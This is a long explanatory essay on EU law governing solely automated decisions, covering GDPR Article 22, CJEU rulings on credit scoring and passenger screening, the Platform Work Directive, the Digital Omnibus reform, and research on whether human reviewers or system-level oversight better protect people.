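Review on request is not enough to make a solely automated decision lawful. Under the GDPR, the controller first needs one of three exceptions to the prohibition in Article 22: a contract, an authorising law or the person's explicit consent. A lender that refuses 40,000 applications a day can leave the refusals to software if it can justify doing so, explains them properly and has someone reconsider a refusal when the applicant asks.

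### Contract, consent or a law

The contract exception covers decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person concerned. It suits lenders, insurers and employers. Most of the dispute is over what counts as "necessary". Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, a controller has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work. Wanting faster or more consistent decisions does not always make automation necessary.

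A high volume of decisions can help the controller justify automating them. In the guidelines' example, an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a popular job may need software to remove the irrelevant ones, because people could not practically do it. A landlord with forty applications for a flat could hardly make the same argument. The lender has a better case than the landlord, but a regulator might still ask why it can't automate only the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to staff.

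If the lender relies on explicit consent, the GDPR requires that consent to be a free choice, and applicants can withdraw it at any time. Applicants have little real choice if the lender turns away everyone who objects to automation, so it needs staff to decide applications from those who decline. With 60,000 applications a day and 3% of applicants declining, staff would have to decide 1,800 cases a day. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because someone who needs a job is in a weak position to say no.

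The third exception applies when EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the people affected. Germany's tax code, for example, lets tax offices issue assessments by software alone unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. It requires the software that selects returns for closer attention to also send officials a sufficient random sample to examine in full.

Article 22(4) sets a tighter rule for sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. To base a solely automated decision on such data, the controller needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, rather than just a contract, and must have suitable safeguards in either case. A lender that analyses bank transactions could trigger this rule unintentionally, since regular payments to a union or a clinic can reveal sensitive facts. In 2022,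 the CJEU held that data can count as sensitive even if it reveals such facts only indirectly.

The GDPR's ordinary rules continue to apply as well. In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and EDPS point out that a controller must always choose the least intrusive of the equally effective options. (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.)

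### What the reviewer has to do

A controller that relies on a contract or consent must give people "at least" the rights under Article 22(3) to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. If the controller relies on an authorising law, that law must provide the protection, and in SCHUFA the CJEU counted human intervention as part of that protection.

The reviewer has to meet much the same standard as someone whose review beforehand would have kept the decision outside Article 22, and the Working Party also expects them to consider anything the person adds. Suppose the lender refuses a woman because its records show an unpaid debt, and she replies that the debt belongs to her sister at the same address. A reviewer who runs her application through the software again will get the same refusal, because the record still shows the debt. The reviewer has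 to look at her evidence and be able to approve the loan even though the score hasn't changed.

Review on request reaches only the people who ask for it, and only after they have been refused. The GDPR normally gives a controller one month to respond to such a request, with up to two more months for complex cases or large numbers of requests. It does not suspend the decision in the meantime. A month's delay may not matter much for a kitchen renovation loan, but it could easily make someone lose a house they were trying to buy.

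### Where audits and testing come in

System-level oversight has a legal role once the controller accepts that its decisions are solely automated. Under Recital 71 of the GDPR, the controller should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and take measures to correct inaccurate data, minimise the risk of errors and prevent discrimination. The Working Party adds that controllers should check the data for bias frequently, audit the algorithms and regularly review whether the decisions are accurate. They should repeat these measures while the system is in use, not only when they design it.

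Although the lender's credit committee could not claim to have taken part in each refusal, it can still correct errors that affect many applicants. Suppose it finds that the software wrongly refuses people who have recently changed their surname, because it cannot match them to their repayment history. Fixing the matching could prevent hundreds of mistaken refusals a month, including refusals of people who would never have complained.

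However, the lender cannot offer the audit in place of human intervention, because the words "at least" in Article 22(3) make the individual rights a minimum. If better testing cuts wrongful refusals from 800 a day to 80, each of those 80 applicants still has the right to have a person look at their case. The lender also cannot skip the testing and rely on human intervention, because correcting one woman's file leaves the fault in place for the next applicant with a new surname.

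### What people need to know to contest a decision

An applicant who is told only "your application was unsuccessful" has nothing to contest. The CJEU addressed this problem in February 2025 in a case about the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had relied on the company's automated assessment to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month, according to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was in fact good, which gave her reason to question the refusal.

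An Austrian court had already made a final ruling that the company owed her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the GDPR's rules on access to personal data. But what the company had to disclose was still disputed. The CJEU held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that let her understand which of her data it had used and how.

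The company cannot meet this duty by handing over the algorithm, because most people would not understand a complex formula. The Court suggested that the company could instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. In the earlier example, the lender might tell the woman that she would have got the loan without the £1,900 debt, so she would know what to dispute. A general statement that the software considers "payment behaviour" would not help her.

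The duty to explain covers what the system actually did in the person's case, which may be hard to work out when a lender's model combines hundreds of factors. If the lender can't tell why its software refused someone, it will struggle to explain the refusal, and its reviewer will struggle to reconsider it. Lenders therefore have good reason to test whether a model can produce usable explanations before relying on Article 22(2).

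The CJEU did not accept trade secrecy, a common objection from companies, as a general ground for refusing an explanation. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests. National law may not set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The CJEU's judgment in *CK contre Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) is helpful, but it came three years after the Vienna administrative court referred its questions in February 2022. The customer had to wait that long for a ruling that she had a right to an explanation of why she was refused a €10 phone contract.

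In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated decisions adequately. The company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit records, and the customers had asked for the reasons. The fine suggests that a controller that can arguably rely on an exception can still break the law if it doesn't respond adequately to such requests.

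Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer makes a significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system and the affected person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure.

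The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not depend on the decision being solely automated, unlike the one at issue in Dun & Bradstreet. In the Amsterdam litigation against Uber, a driver could not demand an explanation of the algorithm because a person had meaningfully reviewed the case. Article 86 would help someone in that position if the system is on the high-risk list. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so applicants refused by software alone would mainly use the GDPR. It also does not give anyone a right to have the decision reconsidered.

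It is debatable whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Lawmakers postponed the main duties in the chapter on high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 86 is outside that chapter but depends on it to define which systems are high-risk.

### Complaints to online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies a similar idea to content moderation. A platform may let software remove a post, suspend an account or stop a user from earning money, but it must give the user at least six months to complain, free of charge. Under Article 20(6), the platform may not decide that complaint solely by automated means, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision.

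This rule is broader than Article 22 in one respect, because it applies even when the original decision has no serious effects. If a platform removes a single holiday photo, the user can insist on human involvement in the complaint. Very small platforms are generally exempt.

Article 20(6) requires supervision and also rules out decisions made solely by automated means. On the better reading, software may sort the complaints and suggest answers, but a person has to take part in deciding each one. The word "supervision" is loose enough that a platform could argue that a qualified employee supervises the decisions by watching the overall reversal rate while software closes 10,000 complaints an hour. But if that met both requirements, the rule against solely automated decisions would add little.

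The DSA does not replace Article 22 of the GDPR where both apply. If a platform's software closes the account of a trader who earns a living there, the platform must meet one of Article 22's exceptions as well as provide the complaints process the DSA requires.

### The proposed reform of Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would remove the right not to be subject to significant decisions that are solely automated, and would instead list the cases in which controllers may make them. It would also let a controller rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

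EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* objects that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The difference is partly one of emphasis, because allowing decisions "only if" certain conditions are met permits the same decisions as prohibiting them "unless" those conditions are met. The wording could still affect doubtful cases, since courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

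EDRi's objection to the contract exception is stronger. If a company can ignore the possibility of human decisions, it can design a service around automation and then argue that the service needs automation. An online lender that promises an answer in ten seconds would make human review impossible by choosing that deadline. EDRi calls this argument circular, and it is hard to disagree unless the exception also depends on whether the customer needed an answer that fast.

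The data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, were less hostile. They welcomed the attempt at clarification and agreed that a merely theoretical possibility of a human decision should not rule out automation. EDRi reads the current law as requiring automation to be indispensable. Because they disagree about what the exception already means, it is difficult to say how much the proposal would change.

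Even so, the authorities asked lawmakers to keep the language of a prohibition, in line with SCHUFA, and to confirm that individuals can still invoke the right. They also wanted to move the sentence about human alternatives from the article to recital 38 and clarify the test, so that automation is necessary only if the controller has no equally effective and less intrusive means, "automated or not". Under that test, the ten-second lender would have to consider human review, but could reject it if it was less effective.

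The member states moved some way towards the authorities' position. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (April 2026) describes a version that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions, and still frames it as an individual right. Recital 38 clarifies that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could also be made without software. EDRi had already welcomed the removal of the structural changes from an earlier draft.

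The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, contains the same clarification. But its recital omits the authorities' phrase "automated or not" and mentions only a comparison between equally effective *automated* solutions. A lender could read this as permission to compare one scoring model with another without considering human decision-making. The draft keeps the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, so the reform would affect when a controller may automate much more than what it owes people afterwards.

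Supporters of bolder reform dislike this approach for the opposite reason. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that the Council is trimming the legal text and expanding the recitals, which gives more power to the regulators whose strict readings prompted the reform. The criticism is of the whole package, but it applies well to Article 22 because recitals are not binding, so regulators would keep considerable influence over what "necessary" means.

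Another part of the package could affect people who want to contest a decision, because they use an access request to obtain the explanation described in Dun & Bradstreet. The Commission proposed letting controllers refuse requests from people who abuse this right for purposes other than data protection. A lender might try to use that wording against an applicant who wants the information to contest a loan refusal. The EDPB and EDPS objected that the CJEU allows people to seek access for other purposes, and recommended asking whether the person has an abusive intention. The Council of the EU has adopted that idea in its drafts.

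White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments settled their position in October, and that talks with the European Parliament can begin once Parliament has agreed its own. White's summary of the governments' position covers personal data, AI training and cookies, but mentions no change to Article 22. EU leaders had called for agreement on the whole package by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely. Until the law changes, controllers have to comply with Article 22 as it stands.

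### People who never ask

The main objection to review on request is that it helps only those who ask for it. Suppose 2% of the lender's 40,000 daily refusals, or 800, are wrong. If one refused applicant in 200 contests the decision, and those wrongly refused are no more likely to do so than the rest, four of the 800 get a review. Even if one in 20 of the wrongly refused applicants contested the decision, 760 would get no review.

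The people who contest a decision may also not be the ones who most need help. Contesting takes time, confidence and some idea of what went wrong. Someone who has just lost a job and received three refusals in a week may assume the software was right.

Other people never learn that software made the decision. The GDPR requires controllers to disclose automated decision-making, but they usually do so in a privacy notice when they collect the data, perhaps weeks before the refusal. Employers who wrongly believe that their recruiters decide every case will not disclose it at all. EDRi argues that weaker information duties would shift more of the burden onto individuals, who would have to work out for themselves which rights they have.

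Better notice would solve part of this problem. The Working Party recommends that the decision come with a link to an appeals process, a timetable for the review and a named contact. This is good practice rather than an explicit duty, but it takes little effort. The DSA goes further and generally requires platforms to give users reasons for a restriction and tell them whether the decision involved automated means. The Omnibus would exempt some businesses from telling people how their data is used, but the Council of the EU excludes controllers that make Article 22 decisions from this exemption.

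One complaint can also help people who never complained. If a reviewer finds that the software confused two sisters at one address, the lender can search for other applicants with the same problem, and its duty to minimise errors gives it a strong legal reason to do so. Unions and other organisations can help people complain together. The Dutch fine against Uber resulted from drivers' complaints, but the process took years, and most refused borrowers have no union to represent them.

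These replies work only if the controller treats complaints as evidence about its system. Having few complaints is weak evidence that the decisions are correct, because people may not have known they could object. The share of contested decisions that reviewers reverse is more informative, though contested decisions are a small and unusual group. The DSA requires most platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse a decision. The GDPR does not require this, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a lender's reviewers overturn half of the refusals they see or none.

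## Where does the law insist on a person for every case, whatever the volume?

EU law requires a person to deal with every adverse case in at least two fields, and neither rule has an exception for a heavy workload. Police may not act on a computer's match against an air passenger until an official has reviewed it. A company such as Uber must have a person make any decision to block a worker's account, although most member states have yet to write that rule into national law. Review on request would often come too late in both fields, because a passenger detained at the gate misses the flight and a courier whose account is blocked loses that evening's earnings.

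### Screening every air passenger

Under the 2016 Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send booking data on everyone who flies between the EU and a country outside it to a national office called a passenger information unit. The data include names, itineraries, and contact, payment and luggage details. The unit uses the data to look for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive. Belgium's Constitutional Court then asked the EU Court of Justice whether the directive was compatible with fundamental rights.

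In *Ligue des droits humains*, the CJEU (2022) upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Under the directive, software first compares each passenger's data with databases of wanted people and objects, or with criteria that the unit has set in advance. If the software finds a match, an official must examine it "by non-automated means" before the unit can pass it on to the police or another authority. That authority may not take a decision that seriously affects the passenger based only on the automated result. If the official and the software disagree, the official's finding should prevail.

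The rule resembles Article 22 of the GDPR but does not apply it, because passenger information units fall under separate EU rules on how police and similar authorities process data. The judgment therefore shows how the Court thinks about human review, but does not interpret the word "solely" in Article 22.

The Court had good reason to distrust the hits. It cited Commission figures showing that in 2018 and 2019, individual review found at least five out of six to be wrong. Software with that error rate among its hits can still be right about most passengers. Suppose it screens 100,000 passengers and flags 60, 50 of them wrongly. It has wrongly flagged only one passenger in 2,000, but an officer who treats every hit as proof will be wrong five times out of six.

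These errors did not make the screening unlawful, partly because it had already helped identify passengers who did present a risk. But the Court held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check that follows, so the screening would be very hard to justify without it.

### Nobody looks at the passengers without a hit

Reviewing only the hits takes far less work than reviewing every passenger. Even if an official spends an hour on each of the 60 hits, the unit needs about eight people on eight-hour shifts. Spending three minutes on each of the 100,000 passengers would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people on the same shifts. So the software screens everyone, and officials review every hit but none of the other 99,940 passengers.

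This is easier to accept because those 99,940 people travel as planned, and no authority has made a decision against them that a person should have checked. The Court still regarded the screening as a serious interference with their privacy.

The arrangement does little to catch dangerous passengers the software misses. The Court mentioned that such "false negatives" were possible but gave no figure for them. It had a figure for false matches because people had examined the hits. Checking a random sample of the remaining passengers would hardly help. If one passenger in a million is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none, and the check would intrude on 1,000 people nobody suspects.

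The saving also depends on hits being rare. A lender that refuses 40,000 of its 60,000 daily applicants would still have to review two-thirds of all cases if it treated each refusal as a hit.

### What the reviewers have to check

The Court requires member states to give the officials clear and precise rules, and each unit needs objective criteria for reviewing a hit. The official must check whether the hit concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates. The unit may not pass on a hit if no reasonable suspicion remains after the review, or if there is reason to believe that the processing leads to discriminatory results.

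An official may struggle to detect discrimination from a single file. Suppose the criteria flag people who pay for one-way tickets in cash. One false hit looks like an ordinary mistake, but the records of 200 reviews may show that most of the false hits fall on one migrant community. The Court requires the units to document their reviews, which makes it possible to find such patterns. It also requires them to review the criteria regularly and use what they have learned to reduce false hits.

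These duties amount to extensive system-level oversight. The unit must design non-discriminatory criteria that flag as few innocent people as possible. Its data protection officer and the national supervisory authority must be able to monitor the processing, including the criteria and the databases. But the Court held that the unit must still review every hit individually, so excellent criteria and a clean audit would not exempt it from reviewing any passenger's hit.

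The Court added that the units and their supervisors must have the staff and equipment they need for these reviews. A government that employs too few officials could not easily use the shortage as an excuse.

### Software that changes its own criteria

The PNR Directive allows the units to use only "pre-determined" criteria. According to the Court, this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

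The Court was also worried that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the official has little to verify and the individual review may become pointless. The passenger may also be unable to challenge the result effectively in court. The authorities don't have to reveal the criteria during the procedure, but passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work. They need this information even to decide whether to go to court (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

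It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that has stopped learning. If a unit trains a model on past cases, has officials approve it and then freezes it, the model can't change its own criteria, so they are arguably "pre-determined". But the Court's concern about opacity applies just as strongly if nobody can work out why the model flagged a passenger. Either way, the ruling interprets one directive and does not prohibit machine learning in other areas.

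### Blocking a worker's account

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that use automated systems to organise people's work through an app or website. About 43 million people in the EU work this way, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive's rules on human oversight protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

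Suppose a courier delivers meals for a platform whose software sets the pay for each delivery and chooses which jobs to offer. Under Article 10, the platform has to oversee the software and evaluate how its decisions affect workers, at least every two years and with the involvement of workers' representatives. It must have enough staff for this, with the training and authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss or punish these staff for doing their job.

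Under Article 11, the courier can ask for an explanation of a decision that the software took or supported, discuss the decision with a contact person and request a review. The platform must answer the request for review in writing within two weeks, roughly half the time the GDPR normally allows. If the platform refuses to pay for a delivery or blocks the courier's account, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Article 11 does not cover self-employed workers who count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation, which has its own rules on review.

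The deadline for correcting a decision can pass before the platform has to answer a request for review. If a decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform has to correct it within two weeks of making it. A courier who requests a review on the tenth day may not get an answer until the twenty-fourth, ten days after the correction was due.

Article 10(5) requires more than explanation and review for the most serious decisions. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exceptions for contracts, consent or authorising laws. It also covers temporary suspensions, with no exception for urgent cases. If a platform's software proposes 500 suspensions a day and each takes twenty minutes to consider, the platform needs about 21 people on eight-hour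 shifts.

The directive doesn't say how carefully the human must consider each case. If a platform had one employee click "confirm" on 500 suspensions in an hour, at about seven seconds each, that would probably not be enough. The directive's recitals describe the rule as an addition to the GDPR, under which token involvement already counts as no involvement, so it would be strange if the stricter rule could be met with weaker review.

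The line between assigning work and restricting an account is also unclear. The recitals define a restriction as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to assignments. In 2020, as Simet and Bacciarelli recount, a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. Under Article 10(5), a person might have to make such a decision. But if every choice to offer a job to one courier instead of another were a restriction, platforms could hardly use software to assign work, and the directive was plainly written on the assumption that they would.

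### Two duties in the same article

The Platform Work Directive is strong evidence that EU lawmakers regard system-level oversight and individual review as separate duties, because Article 10 contains both. Even if a platform evaluated its software every month and employed a large oversight team, Article 10(5) would still require a person to decide on each suspension. If the evaluation counted as a human decision, Article 10(5) would have no purpose.

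The power to override a decision is not enough either. Article 10(2) already gives oversight staff that power, so lawmakers must have meant something more when they required a human being to *take* the decision.

The remedies also differ. When an evaluation finds that automated decisions have infringed workers' rights, Article 10(3) requires the platform to prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or ending its use. Article 11(3) requires the platform to correct the particular decision or, if that is impossible, to compensate the worker.

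This evidence has limits, because a directive on platform work cannot change what Article 22 of the GDPR means for a bank. The directive's recitals suggest that lawmakers thought the GDPR did not go far enough. The GDPR's minimum for solely automated decisions is the right to obtain human intervention, while Article 10(5) of the directive requires a human decision from the start. The comparison also supports reading Article 14 of the AI Act to mean that people must be able to intervene but need not check each decision. The same EU institutions adopted both laws in 2024, and only the Platform Work Directive states that a human being must take certain decisions.

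### A deadline most countries missed

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four did so on time, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive.

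Some large countries are far behind. France's labour minister had said in advance that the country would be late. Simet and Bacciarelli count eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft law by 1 December. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the chamber representing Germany's federal states had recently urged the government to present one. On the day of the deadline, the Commission called on member states to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

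The delay matters because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country has turned it into national law. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a courier in Berlin cannot invoke Article 10(5) directly against a delivery company. For now, the courier has to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 22 can still lead to heavy fines, as the Dutch case against Uber shows. But with a clear national rule, drivers would not have to argue over whether an exception applied.

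### Decisions that call for judgement

Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automated means only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. For example, if a town must give a parking permit to anyone who lives on a certain street, software can check the address and issue the permit, provided a law allows this. If the town *may* also give permits to carers in cases of hardship, an official has to take part in those decisions, because someone must judge what hardship means for a particular applicant.

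Section 35a has no exception for authorities that make many decisions, so a town with 50,000 hardship applications is in the same position as one with five. However, the section is part of an ordinary statute, so the German parliament can set different rules for particular fields, as it has in the tax code.

Even simple decisions can go wrong, so Section 24 of the same German Act requires an authority that uses automated systems to consider relevant facts that the applicant has stated and the system would not pick up. If a resident writes in the comments box that the address register is out of date, the town must consider this even though its software reads only the address field.

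French law puts less weight on discretion and more on control of the software. In a decision of 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council accepted a law that let authorities base some individual decisions solely on an algorithm. Among the several safeguards it relied on, anyone who challenged a decision could have the authority reconsider it without relying on the algorithm alone. The Council also barred authorities from basing a decision solely on an algorithm that could revise its own rules without their control and approval. Four years later, the EU Court of Justice set a very similar limit for passenger screening, but it required human review of every hit, while the French rules rely on review after a challenge.

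### What the strict rules have in common

High error rates help explain the passenger rule, and perhaps the platform rule. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on what workers reported, and they may not know whether software or a person blocked them. It also covers only Texas, so it doesn't measure how often platforms in Europe make mistakes. But if even a tenth of suspensions were wrong, many people would lose income for no reason.

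The directive relies on the seriousness of the harm and gives no error rate. A blocked account can take away someone's livelihood overnight. For passengers, the harm comes from the state's power to stop, search or arrest them. The AI Act's two-person check for biometric identification also covers cases where a false match can have such consequences.

The severity of the harm only partly explains which decisions require a person. Losing a chance to buy a house can be worse than a one-day suspension from a delivery app, yet the GDPR lets a lender automate the refusal if an exception applies. This may be because the strictest rules mostly protect something people already have, such as their freedom to travel or their current source of income, while a loan applicant is asking for something new. The distinction is imperfect, and the Digital Services Act requires human involvement even for much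 smaller harms, though only after a user complains.

### Has volume ever excused an authority?

In at least two cases about large-scale data processing, the EU Court of Justice has still required individual review. Besides the passenger case, *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by a judge at the Court, discusses *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). That case concerned French and Belgian laws on communications data, including automated analysis of who contacts whom, when and from where. The analysis could cover all users of phone and internet services, and so nearly the whole population. The Court allowed it only during a serious threat to national security and for a strictly limited time. Even then, a person must re-examine each positive result before an authority takes any measure against the individual.

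As in the passenger case, the Court separately required regular checks that the models, criteria and databases were reliable and up to date.

An older case suggests that authorities cannot rely on another country's database instead of assessing each person themselves. Spain refused entry or a visa to two Algerian men, both married to Spanish citizens, solely because Germany had entered alerts about them in a shared border database. The alerts gave no reasons. In 2006, the Court held that Spain should first have verified whether the men posed a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat. Biltgen acknowledges that a shared database requires some automatic trust between countries, but Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court, warned that copying an unlawful alert would repeat the original mistake.

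Lawmakers do make allowances that the Court has not, mainly by choosing which decisions a person must take. The Platform Work Directive requires a person to make any decision to suspend a courier, but lets software set the pay for each delivery, subject to evaluation and review on request. Its recitals justify the rule on suspensions by their serious impact and do not mention volume. But a platform may set prices thousands of times for every account it suspends, and a duty to have people set each price would be almost impossible to meet. Similarly, German tax offices can issue assessments by software because parliament authorised it, not because the offices themselves decided they had too many files.

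The Court has not had to decide what happens if software produces more hits than any authority could review. Suppose a passenger information unit can examine 500 hits a day and its software produces 5,000. On the Court's reasoning, the unit may not pass the other 4,500 to the police until an official has reviewed them. It could hire more officials or, as it has a duty to do anyway, make its criteria more precise so that they flag fewer innocent people.

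## Which protects people better, checking each decision or overseeing the system?

The evidence does not show that either approach protects people better overall. Reviewers who check each decision miss some of the software's mistakes and add some of their own. People who oversee the whole system can find faults that are not visible in any single file, but they often cannot tell whom those faults have harmed. Some arguments for individual review do not depend on accuracy, though some of these require only that the applicant can reach a person in time.

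### An experiment with biased advice

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend money to. The applicants were 528 members of the public, according to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. These applicants had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game that showed how much of a loan they would pay back. Each professional chose between the applicants in twelve pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

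One group of 460 professionals decided without AI. Another 477 received recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The other 474 used a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

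Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, while those using the generic AI discriminated against women and Italian applicants. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared, but the nationality bias remained.

The participants often went against the AI. Even when its overall grades for two applicants were two points apart, they chose the one with the better grade only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. The participants' own preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one.

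This result suggests that counting overrides is a poor way to measure oversight. A reviewer can reject the software's advice often and still leave its bias in place, because the rejections reflect the reviewer's preferences rather than the software's errors.

Thirteen participants also joined interviews and workshops. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the research that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

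The professionals had only six facts about each applicant and could not ask questions or request documents. A loan officer who can phone the applicant might do better, but a reviewer with ten seconds per file probably would not, because they have no time to call.

Gaudeul and colleagues call making the AI fair in advance "systemic" oversight and letting people override it "individual" oversight. In the experiment, making the AI fair removed the gender gap across a whole group of decisions, while letting people override the generic AI did not stop it from creating one. The hiring model's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 84.5% when it could no longer use gender and nationality. Because a person made the final choice in every group, the experiment does not show how the fair AI would have performed with people who only monitored it.

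### Reviewers in a hurry

Specialists working on a familiar task may be better reviewers, but they also change correct answers to wrong ones. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later while seeing an AI's estimates. Each time, they assessed half the images under a time limit.

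The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but they sometimes abandoned a correct estimate because the AI gave a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of such reversals at about 7%. Earlier research in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger, because the experts relied on the AI more, but it did not make the reversals more frequent. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

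The study tested only 28 people on one task, so it cannot establish a general error rate. But it shows how average accuracy can improve while some individuals end up worse off. A hospital might correctly report that its doctors were more accurate with AI, even though a few patients got a wrong result that their doctor would have got right without it.

The effort it takes to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Suppose a lender's staff can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to reverse it. The lender may only want to discourage careless reversals, but it has also made a wrong refusal easier to confirm than to correct.

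Explaining the software's advice does not reliably solve the problem. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case notes. When the software gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became less accurate.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested specialists on tasks that fitted their work.

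Laboratory results may therefore make professional reviewers look worse than they are. This is less reassuring for a company that makes a million decisions a day, because reviewers who work through thousands of files per shift are much like the Mechanical Turk workers, who are paid to finish quickly and have little reason to look closely.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents can make people less effective supervisors. When an agent keeps asking for permission, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers trusted that an agent would follow its plan, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. Long-term users may also lose the skills they need to notice mistakes.

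This is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and some of its evidence comes from users' accounts, but its practical suggestions are sensible. Companies could rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue, build in pauses and give them enough ordinary work to keep their skills. All of these measures take time, which a company hopes to save by using agents.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

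While the AI Act was still a proposal, Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) used findings like these to argue against relying on reviewers in general. Green examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. All 41 relied on people being able to oversee an algorithm's individual outputs, but Green argues that most research suggests people cannot do this reliably.

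In real use, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode risk-assessment tools, but typically to detain people the tools had recommended releasing. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Green also objects that requiring human review makes bad systems look acceptable. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Better reviewers might have prevented that arrest, but the people who chose such an inaccurate system were responsible for a much larger problem.

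A Wisconsin case shows that courts can have the same habit. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult the risk tool COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough for that purpose. The judge's discretion doesn't establish that the score is good enough.

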